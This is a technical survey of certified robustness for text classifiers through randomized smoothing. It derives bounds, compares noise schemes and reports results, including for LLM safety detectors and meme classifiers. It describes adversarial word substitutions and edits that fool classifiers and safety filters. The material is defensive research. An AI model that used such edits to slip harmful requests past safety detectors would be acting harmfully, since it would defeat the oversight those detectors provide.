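# Randomized smoothing of text classifiers over word and token edits

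## What smoothing a text classifier does and what it can guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's output provably stable against small changes to its input. A text classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate. The smoothed classifier uses the original one to label many copies of the text in which some words have been randomly hidden, removed, swapped or shuffled, and returns the most frequent label. For many texts, a short calculation then proves that an attacker cannot change this result by editing up to a certain number of words. The calculation uses only the labels the original classifier gives, not its inner workings, so the method works for networks of any size.

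A proof is needed because very small edits can mislead an ordinary classifier. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give the example of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, the language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It labelled the sentence "A worthwhile way to spend two hours." positive, but changing "spend" to "expend" or misspelling "worthwhile" as "w0rthwhile" made it label the sentence negative. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran a program that searches for such replacements against a BERT classifier of film reviews, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%. *S-GBT* (2026) cites recent work in which adversarial edits also mislead large language models used as classifiers.

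Training a classifier on attacked texts makes it more robust, but mostly against the attack that produced those texts. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which the benefit shrank against attacks absent from training. A proof of robustness would also cover attacks that nobody has devised yet.

The direct way to get a guarantee is to run the classifier on every text the attacker could produce. If a text has 20 words and each word has 10 synonyms, every position has 11 options, including the original word, so the attacker can choose among 11²⁰ texts, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Labelling them all at a million texts a second would take about 21 million years. If the attacker can replace at most three words, the number falls to about 1.16 million, which is manageable, but only while the synonym list is short and the defender knows it. If the attacker can use any of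 30,000 words, roughly the size of BERT's vocabulary, three replacements allow about 3 × 10¹⁶ texts.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies which kinds of edits the attacker may make, and how many. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) sorts word-level attacks into substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. In the narrow version of substitution, the attacker must pick from a synonym set, a fixed list of permitted replacements for each word. In the wide version, any string of characters is allowed, so "w0rthwhile" counts as one replaced word. Edits are counted in tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. Most of the experiments split text at white space, so each token is a word.

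The literature uses two measures of how far an edited text is from the original. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. The edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For example, "I really like the movie" and "I like the movie lots" have a Hamming distance of 4, because they match only in the first position, and an edit distance of 2, because deleting "really" and adding "lots" turns the first into the second.

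The choice of distance affects which attacks a guarantee covers. If the attacker adds "lots" and deletes nothing, the texts differ in length and the Hamming distance is undefined. Huang and colleagues point out in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word therefore voids any guarantee stated in Hamming distance. A guarantee stated in edit distance still covers substitutions, because the edit distance between texts of equal length never exceeds the Hamming distance. For example, a guarantee against three edits of any kind also covers three substitutions.

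### From one answer to a vote

The ordinary model that labels each altered copy is the base classifier. The probability distribution from which the alterations come is the smoothing noise. For a given text and a given label, the class share is the exact probability that the base classifier returns that label on a randomly altered copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest class share. In symbols, with f for the base classifier, T(x) for a random alteration of the text x, and g for the smoothed classifier:

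p_c(x) = P[ f(T(x)) = c ], and g(x) = the label c for which p_c(x) is largest.

*CluCERT* (2025) uses the same definition for large language models.

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The base classifier labels five copies of the changed sentence, each with two of its five words hidden at random. It labels "I ___ like ___ movie" positive, "I truly ___ this ___" negative, and "I ___ ___ this movie" neutral. It labels the other two copies, which both still contain "like", positive, so the smoothed classifier returns positive with three votes out of five.

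Three fifths is an estimate of the class share. In this example the share can be computed exactly, because there are only ten ways to hide two words out of five. There are 15,504 ways to hide 5 words out of 20. (Zeng and colleagues give 1,860,480, which counts every order of picking the same five words separately.) For a film review of 231 words with nine in ten hidden, the number exceeds 10³¹. In practice, one therefore uses a sample, and any guarantee proved from it holds at a stated confidence, often 95% or 99.9%.

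### Why the vote moves slowly

Changing a single word can flip an ordinary classifier's answer, but it can change the share of random copies assigned to a class only by a limited amount, however good the base classifier is. Levine and Feizi (2019) give the clearest account of why in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, using images with randomly hidden pixels. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels and the noise hides most of the image, then most random copies contain none of the changed pixels. Those copies are identical to copies of the original image, so the base classifier must give them the same labels.

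The same arithmetic applies to words. Suppose the noise hides all but two words of a 20-word text, and the attacker replaces one word. That word is visible in one copy out of ten. In the other nine, the original and the attacked text produce the same copy and so the same vote. Even if the base classifier misclassifies every copy that shows the new word, no class's share of the votes can change by more than 0.10.

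Let the correct label start with a class share of 0.80. The table gives the worst that can happen to it.

| Words replaced | Copies showing at least one of them | Lowest possible share of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 19.5% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 36.8% | 0.43 |

With up to three replaced words, the correct label keeps more than half of all votes, so no other label can overtake it. This is a certificate, meaning a proof for one text that no edit in the threat model changes the smoothed classifier's label. The certified radius is the largest number of edited words for which the proof holds, here three. The proof fails at four words, but a successful four-word attack may not exist, because the calculation assumes the worst base classifier compatible with the class share, and the real one is usually less vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues observe, for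 instance, that an attack often stops working even if only some of its replaced words disappear, which Levine and Feizi's argument does not take into account.

The drawback is that the base classifier has to work from a small part of the input. In the example, it has to choose the right label in 80% of cases while seeing only two of the twenty words. Levine and Feizi measured how hiding most of the input affects accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. With 45 pixels visible, the smoothed classifier was right about 97% of the time, and they could certify more than half of the digits against any change to 8 pixels. With 5 pixels visible, accuracy dropped to about 32%.

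Swapping or deleting words can also make the copies overlap, as hiding them does. Noise that swaps words draws each replacement from a perturbation set, the defender's list for that word. "Film" and "movie" may have largely the same list, so either word can lead to the same copy. Deletion handles texts of different lengths, because random removal can reduce both to the same shorter text, as Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues explain in *AdaptDel* (2025).

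### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and proves only that its label does not change under the allowed edits, not that the label is correct. Papers therefore report certified accuracy over a test set, which is the proportion of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate against the stated threat model. If the smoothed classifier mislabels two of five test texts and the other three have certified radii of 1, 2 and 3 edited words, certified accuracy is 60% against one edited word, 40% against two and 20% against three. Because the figure depends on the threat model, it means little when quoted without one.

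Certified accuracy also differs in kind from accuracy under attack. The 20.1% that Ye and colleagues measured is the accuracy under one attack program, and a better program might lower it further. Their smoothed BERT classifier reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on film reviews. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no attacker who stays within their synonym sets can push accuracy on those test texts below that figure, even by replacing every word of a review. The guarantee does not cover replacement words from outside the synonym sets.

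### From pixels to words

Smoothing for text classifiers follows a method developed for image classification. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed smoothing as a provable defence, but the radius they could guarantee was smaller than the true one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class shares alone. They add Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel value. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and can, in their phrase, "drown out" that change. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, they certified 49% of test images as correct under any change with a Euclidean length below 0.5, which is enough to shift one pixel by half its range. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

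Gaussian noise can be added only to numbers, so it can't be applied directly to words. Numbering the vocabulary would not solve this, because neighbouring numbers would belong to unrelated words. Texts also vary in length, while the images in these experiments all have the same number of pixels.

A partial workaround is to add the noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. Zhang and colleagues do this for inserted words in *Text-CRS*. The resulting guarantee covers a distance between embeddings, which is hard to translate into a number of edited words. According to Huang and colleagues in *AdaptDel*, guarantees of this type typically fail to cover even small edit distances. Levine and Feizi's method of hiding pixels is easier to adapt to text, because counting changed pixels corresponds obviously to counting changed words.

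Hiding a word requires something to put in its place, and the vocabulary of BERT-type models includes a mask symbol, a token that stands for a missing word. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each text at random, replaced four fifths of those with the mask symbol and a tenth with random tokens, left the rest unchanged, and trained the model to predict the originals. BERT and close relatives such as RoBERTa have therefore already been trained on text with gaps. But that training masked only about 12% of the tokens, and smoothing often hides 80% or 90%, so the base classifier still needs training of its own.

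### The texts in the experiments

Papers in this area reuse the same few datasets. Text length matters because three edited words are a large part of a 19-word sentence but a tiny part of a long article.

| Dataset | Task | Typical length in words |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of sentences from film reviews, 2 labels | about 19 |
| AG News | topic of a news item: world, sports, business or science | 38 |
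| Amazon reviews | opinion of a product, 2 or 5 labels | 81 (2-label version) |
| SpamAssassin | spam or legitimate e-mail | 228 |
| IMDB | sentiment of film reviews, 2 labels | 231 |
| LUN | unreliable or trustworthy news | 270 |
| SatNews | satirical or genuine news | 385 |

Most of the lengths are averages from *CERT-ED*. The Amazon figure comes from *Text-CRS*, whose counts for AG News and IMDB, 43 and 215, differ a little from those in the table. The SST-2 length follows from Zeng and colleagues' result that one word made up 5.26% of the median text.

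AG News texts are short because Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) kept only the title and description of each article when they assembled the dataset for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. They also made two Amazon review datasets, one with five star ratings and one with only positive and negative labels. Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 24.92% on Amazon reviews with five labels, while *Text-CRS* reports between 80% and 90% for the same method on the two-label version. These results are not directly comparable, because choosing among five ratings is a much harder task and the base classifiers also differ.

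Huang and colleagues added the SpamAssassin, LUN and SatNews datasets to their tests because spammers and publishers of false news gain from a wrong label, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to attack a classifier of news topics.

### The order of work

Producing a certificate starts with choosing the threat model, because a proof about substitutions cannot later be extended to cover inserted words. The next step is to choose noise that often turns a text and its edited versions into the same random copy. The noise alone determines the bound, which is the most that a given number of edits can change a class share. The base classifier is then trained on texts altered by the same noise. The trained classifier labels random copies of the text in question, and these labels give an estimate of the winning class share. The radius is the largest number of edits at which the winning label, on that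 estimate, still keeps its lead.

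## Deriving the guarantee from the noise distribution

The earlier argument for hidden words relied on copies that show none of the edited words. When the noise instead swaps words for random others, the copies can't be separated so cleanly, because almost any copy of the original text could also have come from the edited text, with a different probability. A more general argument covers both kinds of noise. It uses the noise probabilities and the class share on the original text to calculate the lowest possible class share on the edited text.

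*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends the exact Gaussian bound of Cohen and colleagues to many other kinds of noise, including noise on discrete data such as words.

### The worst classifier with the same class share

Suppose the correct label c has class share p on the original text x, and the attacker turns x into x′. Measuring the share on every possible x′ would take far too long. Lee and colleagues instead consider every conceivable classifier f′ whose class share on x is p, and look for the one with the lowest share on x′. With T for the random alteration, as before:

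lowest share = minimum over f′ of P[ f′(T(x′)) = c ], subject to P[ f′(T(x)) = c ] = p.

The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so its share on x′ is at least this minimum. If the minimum is above one half for every x′ in the threat model, the text is certified.

Searching over all classifiers is much easier than analyzing one. The search allows any assignment of labels to the copies, so the calculation depends only on the copies' probabilities and requires no facts about neural networks.

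### Filling the cheapest copies first

Each possible copy z has a probability P(z) of arising from the original text and a probability Q(z) of arising from the edited one. The worst classifier gives label c to copies whose P adds up to p and whose Q adds up to as little as possible. These are the copies with the lowest likelihood ratio Q(z)/P(z), which measures probability under the edited text per unit of probability under the original.

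Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe this as a fractional knapsack problem, the textbook exercise of filling a bag with divisible goods that have different values per kilogram. The solution has four steps:

1. Put all copies with the same ratio into one group, and add up P and Q within each group.
2. Sort the groups from the lowest ratio to the highest.
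3. Take whole groups in that order for as long as the total of P stays at or below p, then take the fraction of the next group that brings it to exactly p.
4. Add up Q over everything taken. This is the lowest possible share on the edited text.

For example, the vocabulary might have only three words, "good", "fine" and "bad". The noise keeps each word with probability 0.8 and replaces it with each of the other two with probability 0.1. The attacker changes one "good" to "bad". The two texts agree at all other positions, so those positions contribute the same factors to P and Q, and these cancel out of the ratio.

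| Word in the copy at the edited position | P (from the original) | Q (from the edited text) | Ratio Q/P |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| fine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

Suppose the class share on the original text is 0.95. The "good" copies supply 0.80 of it and add 0.10 to the share on the edited text. The "fine" copies supply another 0.10 and add 0.10. The last 0.05 has to come from the "bad" copies, where it is multiplied by 8 and adds 0.40. The total is 0.60, so the correct label keeps its majority with any base classifier, and the text is certified against one replaced word.

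This order is the best one because any departure from it can be improved. Suppose a classifier used copies from one group while there were still unused copies in another group that was more likely under the original text, relative to the edited text. Moving a little probability from the first group to the second would keep the share on the original text at p and lower the share on the edited text. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best way to tell from one observation which of two distributions produced it is to set a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. The worst base classifier uses such a cut-off, returning the correct label when the copy looks as though it came from the original text.

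Lee and colleagues also show that the lowest share never decreases when p increases. Because of this result, a cautious lower estimate can replace p, which is never known exactly, and the certificate remains valid.

### All edited texts at once

The calculation so far covers a single edited text, but a certificate has to cover every edited text. Lee and colleagues prove that the bound depends only on the number of edited words when the noise keeps each word with a fixed probability and otherwise picks any other word at random. This noise treats all words and positions alike, so renaming words and renumbering positions can turn any text with r edits into any other text with r edits without changing the probabilities in the table. For a 20-word text, three edits and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, one calculation therefore replaces about 3 × 10¹⁶.

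Chen and colleagues point out that this symmetry is a property of the bound, not the model. A real base classifier's output may change sharply after one edit and not at all after another.

With two edited words in the three-word example, the groups are as follows.

| Ratio Q/P | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 1/8 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

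A class share of 0.95 uses up the first two groups and 0.15 of the third, which gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.18. The proof fails, and the certified radius is one word.

The ratio depends only on the number of edited positions that show the original word minus the number that show the new one. With two edits, this difference runs from −2 to 2, which gives five groups. With r edits there are 2r + 1 groups, whatever the length of the text or the size of the vocabulary. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) introduced this grouping. Lee and colleagues had grouped copies by the number of positions, across the whole input, at which they differ from each of the two inputs. That can produce up to (d + 1)² groups for an input with d positions. On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, Lee and colleagues' calculation took about four days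 for each noise level and radius. Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds.

The older method's four days of computation may be tolerable for images, since they all have the same size and the result can be reused. Texts vary in length, so the method would have to repeat the computation for each length.

Lee and colleagues reverse the calculation, which is convenient in practice. For each radius, they compute the class share at which the guaranteed share after that many edits is exactly one half. In the example, the class share must exceed 0.9375 for one edit and about 0.9922 for two. A text's certified radius is the largest radius whose threshold its class share exceeds, and the same thresholds apply to every text that gets this noise.

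The noise can treat symbols differently, and Bojchevski and colleagues tested a case where it should, using Cora-ML, a network of research papers. The dataset describes each abstract by 2,879 yes/no entries, one for each vocabulary word, and on average only about 51 are "yes". Flipping every entry with probability 0.1 adds about 280 random words. With that noise, the average certified radius was 2.03 words for both additions and removals. When they removed present words with probability 0.6 and added absent ones with probability 0.01, the average rose to 9.99 removed words or 3.38 added words. The calculation still needs only one more group than the number of edits.

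Some text noise is not fully symmetric. When each word has its own perturbation set, some replacements weaken the guarantee more than others, so the bound has to assume the worst ones. When the deletion rate depends on the length of the text, the number of edits alone does not determine the bound either.

### When the bound is a single subtraction

A simpler bound uses the total variation distance between the two distributions of copies. To compute it, one adds up P(z) − Q(z) over all copies for which P is larger. The result is the most by which the probability of any set of copies can differ between the two texts, so a class share cannot fall by more than that:

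share on the edited text ≥ p − total variation distance.

In the one-edit example, the distance is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so subtracting it from the class share gives a lower bound of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. This is too low to show that the class keeps its majority, although the exact minimum is 0.60. Subtraction can never certify an edit under this noise, because even a class share of 1 would give a bound of only 0.30.

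The two bounds agree when the filling stops in the group with ratio 1, which happens here for class shares between 0.8 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the worst classifier also has to include copies that are 8 times as likely to come from the edited text as from the original, and the subtraction does not account for that factor. The exact calculation therefore helps most when the base classifier is nearly unanimous.

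Experiments on images suggest how much certified robustness a looser bound can lose. Lee and colleagues certified one smoothed classifier for black-and-white digits with two bounds. The bound derived from the actual pixel-flipping noise gave an average radius of 3.46 pixels. The Gaussian bound, which they applied by treating the same flips as rounded Gaussian noise, gave 1.80. On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues compared their exact bound with an approximate one by Dvijotham and colleagues. For one changed value, certified accuracy was 54% with the exact bound and 36% with the approximate one. For seven, it was 18% and zero.

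For masking, though, nothing is lost by subtracting. Copies of the original text that show a replaced word have ratio 0, and copies that hide all of them have ratio 1. The worst classifier first takes all copies with ratio 0, which are free, and then pays the full price for the rest. The lowest share is therefore

p − P[ the random copy could not have come from both texts ],

or zero if this is negative. If the noise masks each word independently with probability β, the subtracted term for r edits is 1 − βʳ. Masking a fixed number of words changes only the formula for this term.

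The same holds for the noise that Ye and colleagues use in *SAFER*, which replaces each word with a uniformly random member of its perturbation set. Suppose the sets for "film" and "movie" each contain 100 words and share 90 of them. Each shared word has probability 0.01 under either text, so its ratio is 1, and the ten words found only in the set for "film" have ratio 0. Those ten words have a total probability of 0.10, so replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the smoothed classifier's probability for any class by at most 0.10.

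The formula works only if the sets are equally large. If the set for "movie" had 125 words and included all 100 from the set for "film", every copy of the original could also have come from the edited text, and the formula would subtract nothing. But each shared word would have probability 0.008 instead of 0.01. A class share of 0.95 could fall to 0.76, so a certificate based on the formula would be false.

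All these calculations test whether the correct label keeps more than half of the votes. This is exactly the right test for two labels, but it can be too strict for more, since a label may lead with less than half. Suppose the leading label has a share of 0.60, the runner-up has 0.20, and an attacker can shift any share by at most 0.15. The leader could fall to 0.45, which fails the test, but it would still be ahead of the runner-up, which could rise only to 0.35. Comparing the two labels would therefore certify this input. The comparison requires estimates of several shares at once, and each needs a wider safety margin to keep the overall confidence the same. In the experiments of Bojchevski and colleagues, it certified more inputs at small radii and fewer at large ones, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

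### What "tight" means

Papers call this kind of bound tight, meaning that some base classifier has the observed class share on the original text and exactly the lowest share the bound allows on the edited one. The filling procedure constructs such a classifier. Because it might be the real one, nobody can prove a higher bound from the noise and the class share alone. Ye and colleagues prove that the bound from their subtraction is also tight.

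A tight bound can still certify a radius well below the true one. Lee and colleagues checked this on black-and-white images of digits, which are simple enough to test every change of one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, 95.4% of the test digits were safe and the bound certified 92.1%. With two changed, 92.6% were safe and the bound certified 77.4%. The gap grew from 3.3 to 15.2 percentage points, which suggests that certificates for larger numbers of edits miss a good deal of actual robustness.

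Knowing more about the base classifier rules out some of the worst candidates. Lee and colleagues show this with decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes/no tests. If a tree uses each feature at most once, edits in one branch do not affect another, and one can compute the exact worst case. On a dataset of molecules, the exact lowest share differed from the general bound by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two, which are large differences on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparable shortcut exists for the neural networks that classify text.

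Every ordinary base classifier gives each copy one label, whereas the fractional solution may split a copy between labels. Using this fact can tighten the bound. If the text in the three-word example consisted of the edited word alone, a class share of at least 0.95 would force the classifier to label all three copies correctly, since any two of them supply at most 0.90. The share on the edited text would then be 1 instead of 0.60. Chen and colleagues formulate this version as a 0-1 knapsack, in which each item is either included whole or left out. It never gives a worse bound, but the number of items can grow exponentially with the length of the text, and they use the fractional version in all their experiments. The benefit should also shrink in longer texts, where each group consists of many copies with tiny probabilities and almost any fraction of it can be selected without splitting a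 copy.

Alternatively, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the class share on several related texts and admitting only classifiers that match all the measurements. This turns the knapsack problem into a larger linear program, for which the simple filling order may no longer work. They leave a practical algorithm to future work.

### Uniform replacement compared with masks

Chen and colleagues prove that replacing words with others chosen uniformly at random never gives a smaller certified radius than masking them, for the same class share and the same probability β of altering a word. The result holds when β is at most 1 − 1/V, where V is the number of words in the vocabulary.

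One can produce uniform replacement from masking by masking the text, filling each gap with a random word, and occasionally redrawing a visible word so that the probabilities match. Any classifier of the refilled texts therefore corresponds to a classifier of the masked texts, so the worst case for masking is at least as bad as the worst case for uniform replacement.

But the advantage depends on a small vocabulary. The table gives the lowest share the class can have after one edit, when its share before the edit is 0.95 and the noise alters a word with probability 0.2.

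| Vocabulary size | Lowest share with uniform replacement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.17 |
| 30,000 | 0.15 |

Masking gives 0.15 in every row. In a large vocabulary, the noise almost never picks the attacker's word, so the group that protected the small example nearly disappears. With 30,000 words, uniform replacement does better than masking only when the class share is above about 0.999993. Chen and colleagues prove that the two bounds become equal as the vocabulary grows without limit.

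For real text, then, the choice between the two depends on how well the base classifier handles each kind of copy. Chen and colleagues tested both on language models used as safety detectors, which label requests harmful or harmless. They used 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and altered each token with probability 0.1. For most models, the two gave similar average certified radii, measured in replaced tokens.

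| Detector | Masking | Uniform replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The two bounds are nearly equal for vocabularies of this size, so the difference for Llama-3-8B must come from the detector, which evidently recognised harmful requests less reliably after random replacements than after masking.

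Chen and colleagues obtained these radii by letting the smoothed detector report a request as harmful when the share of "harmful" labels reaches 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. Noise that alters only one token in ten leaves an edited token visible in 90% of the copies, so the bound on that share can hardly exceed 0.10 after one edit. A majority vote therefore could not certify even a single replaced token. After four edits the bound can still be as high as 0.0001, but after five it drops below the threshold of 0.000046, so no request can have a radius above four. When they lengthened the requests by repeating each one five times, the average radius for Llama-3-8B with masking was 3.88, close to this maximum. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six representative configurations, the average radius fell to zero.

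Such a low threshold makes harmful requests hard to hide, but it also means that harmless ones are easily blocked. Chen and colleagues chose the value by testing harmless prompts but did not measure the false alarm rate on a separate set. Their certificates show that the method can protect one label by leaving the other less protected. These certificates should not be compared with radii from ordinary text classification, where either label may be correct.

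### Text combined with an image

Some classifiers take a text together with numerical data, such as a caption and a picture, and an attacker may change both. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a radius certified for the text with word noise and a radius certified for the picture with Gaussian noise are not guaranteed to hold when both inputs change at once.

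In the three-word example, suppose the class share is again 0.95 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is now added to an accompanying image. Replacing one word can lower the share to 0.60. Changing only the image, by a Euclidean length of σ, can lower it to 0.74. The second figure comes from Cohen and colleagues' formula Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where p is the original share, ε is the length of the change, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. Neither attack succeeds alone, but together they can lower the share to about 0.32.

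The correct calculation again takes the copies with the lowest ratios first, but each copy now consists of a text and an image, and its ratio is the product of the text ratio and the image ratio. A copy with a high text ratio may still be taken if its image ratio is low enough, so separate cut-offs for text and image cannot describe which copies are taken.

Let the text groups have probabilities P_g and Q_g and ratio γ_g, as in the tables above, and let s = ε/σ. Delattre and colleagues find the joint cut-off t from

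Σ P_g · Φ( s/2 + (ln t − ln γ_g)/s ) = p,

and the lowest share on the edited input is then

Σ Q_g · Φ( s/2 + (ln t − ln γ_g)/s − s ).

With noise on the text alone, the likelihood ratio jumps from one group to the next, and usually one group has to be split to meet the condition. Gaussian noise spreads each group over a continuous range of ratios, so a single cut-off t always meets the condition exactly, and a simple numerical search finds it. In the example, t is about 5.1. The search takes less than a second per input, while running the base classifier on the default 10,000 noisy copies takes roughly 500 seconds on a modern graphics processor.

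Delattre and colleagues use uniform replacement, arguing that it gives stronger certificates than masking when the attacker appends tokens. The comparison above gives little reason to expect this advantage with a language model's vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and their alteration probability of 0.25, uniform replacement does better against a single edit only if the class share exceeds about 0.999995, and 10,000 copies cannot establish a share above about 0.9995 at 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues also found slightly larger radii for masking, 6.57 tokens against 6.41, when they certified Llama-3-8B against edits in a padded region at the end of a request.

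Delattre and colleagues tested the joint certificate on memes that a safety classifier called LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe as a whole, but whose text and picture it classified as safe separately. The averages are over 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something, and the threshold was the same very low one that Chen and colleagues used. Against tokens added at the end, the joint certificate covered an average of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that assumes an unchanged picture. The average image radius was 3.76 with one added token allowed, compared with 3.99 for an unchanged text. Against edits anywhere in the text, the average fell from 1.02 tokens with an unchanged picture to 0.33 with the joint certificate, so the joint certificate covered no edited tokens for at least two thirds of the memes.

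## Certifying against synonym swaps with random synonym substitution

When noise can replace a word with any of 30,000 others, a certificate rarely covers more than a few edits. If the attacker can only swap words for synonyms, the defender can use noise that draws only from the same small sets of synonyms. The certificate can then sometimes cover a change to every word in the text. SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, uses this idea.

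### Building the perturbation sets

SAFER finds synonyms using GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" also appear in similar contexts, so Ye and colleagues first adjust the vectors with two published methods that pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word's synonym set then contains the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

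The defender's perturbation sets come from the same links. Two words belong to the same connected group if a chain of synonyms connects them. In a group of at most K words, each word's perturbation set is the whole group. In a larger group, it is the K members most similar to that word. The noise independently replaces each word of the text with a member of its set chosen uniformly at random. Each set includes the word itself, so some words stay the same.

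Suppose "film" is a synonym of "movie", "movie" of "picture", and "picture" of "image". There are no other links, and similarity decreases along the chain. All four words form one group, although the attacker can't swap "film" for "image". With K = 3, the sets are as follows.

| Word | Attacker may use | Perturbation set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | movie | film, movie, picture | 1 |
| movie | film, picture | film, movie, picture | 2/3 |
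| picture | movie, image | movie, picture, image | 2/3 |
| image | picture | movie, picture, image | 1 |

The overlap q of a word is the smallest proportion of its perturbation set that it shares with the set of any of its synonyms. "Film" has an overlap of 1 because its only synonym has the same set. "Movie" has an overlap of 2/3 because the attacker can replace it with "picture", whose set lacks "film". With K = 4, all four words would share one set and every overlap would be 1.

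The subtraction bound requires synonyms to have equally large sets. SAFER's construction guarantees this because synonyms always belong to the same group, so their sets either all contain K words or all contain the whole group. A defender who takes synonyms from another source has to make sure that the synonym relation is symmetric. In a list of each word's nearest neighbours, for example, "movie" may appear under "flick" while "flick" does not appear under "movie".

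### From overlaps to a certificate

With the sets in place, certifying a text takes four steps:

1. Look up the overlap of each word in the text.
2. If the attacker may change R words, multiply the R smallest overlaps.
3. Subtract the product from 1. The result is the loss, the most by which any class share can change.
4. Estimate the class shares from random copies. The text is certified if the gap between the two largest shares exceeds twice the loss.

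The product is the probability that a random copy of the original uses only words that could also have come from the attacked text. The test doubles the loss because the attacker may lower the leading class's share and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. In practice, the defender also deducts a margin for sampling error.

If a three-word text has overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 1 and the attacker may change every word, the product of the overlaps is 0.72, so the loss is 0.28 and the gap has to exceed twice that, or 0.56. With two labels, the leading one needs a share above 0.78. If the attacker may change only one word, the worst case is a change to the word with overlap 0.8. The loss is then 0.20, and a share above 0.70 is enough.

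### Certifying a review with every word open to attack

Ye and colleagues let the attacker swap all the words of a text at once, and an average IMDB review has about 230. Even with an overlap of 0.99 per word, the product over 230 words would be about 0.10, so the loss would be 0.90 and the required gap 1.80. No gap can exceed 1, so such a review could not be certified. The product has to stay above one half, which allows at most 68 words with an overlap of 0.99, or six words with an overlap of 0.9.

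The proof still works for many reviews because small groups do not weaken the bound. If a connected group has at most K words, all its members share one perturbation set, so their overlap is exactly 1 and swapping them leaves the product of overlaps unchanged. If every word in a review belongs to such a group, the original and all its attacked versions produce random copies from the same distribution, and the smoothed classifier must give them all the same label. With five synonyms per word, that would cover 6²³⁰ texts, or about 10¹⁷⁹. The samples only have to establish which label is most likely.

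In this special case, a defender could get the same protection without sampling by replacing each word with a fixed representative of its group before classification. Random substitution is more flexible because it can also handle groups of more than K words, as long as the total loss stays small enough.

The protection lowers accuracy because the smoothed classifier can't use any difference between words that share a perturbation set. If a chain of synonyms connected "funny" to "strange", then "a funny film" and "a strange film" would get identical class shares, even if the first is praise and the second is a complaint.

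### Choosing K

Ye and colleagues measured the effect of K on IMDB with a small convolutional network as the base classifier.

| K | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

At K = 20, many words belong to groups that are too large to share one set, and a few such words are enough to make the loss too large for certification. A larger K reduces the loss because more groups fit completely and the sets in the remaining groups overlap more. Two sets of K words from a group of G words share at least 2K − G words. In a group of 120 words, two sets of 20 may have no words in common, while two sets of 100 share at least 80. At K = 250, the whole group fits and the overlap is 1.

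Accuracy without attack barely changes up to K = 100, then falls by 3 points at K = 250 and by another 17 at K = 1000. Going from 250 to 1000 only changes the sets of words whose group has more than 250 members, so such groups must exist and must contain words that matter for the sentiment of a review. No word has hundreds of real synonyms, so long chains must be joining words with different meanings. At K = 1000 nearly every correctly labelled review has a certificate, but the noise has destroyed much of the information the classifier needs to label reviews.

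Certified accuracy peaks at K = 100, which Ye and colleagues use in their other experiments. The best K for another dataset will depend on the size of its groups and how well the base classifier handles loosely related words. Because the sets don't depend on the classifier, the same noise also works with models that don't take whole words as input. A character-level network reached a certified accuracy of 82.03%.

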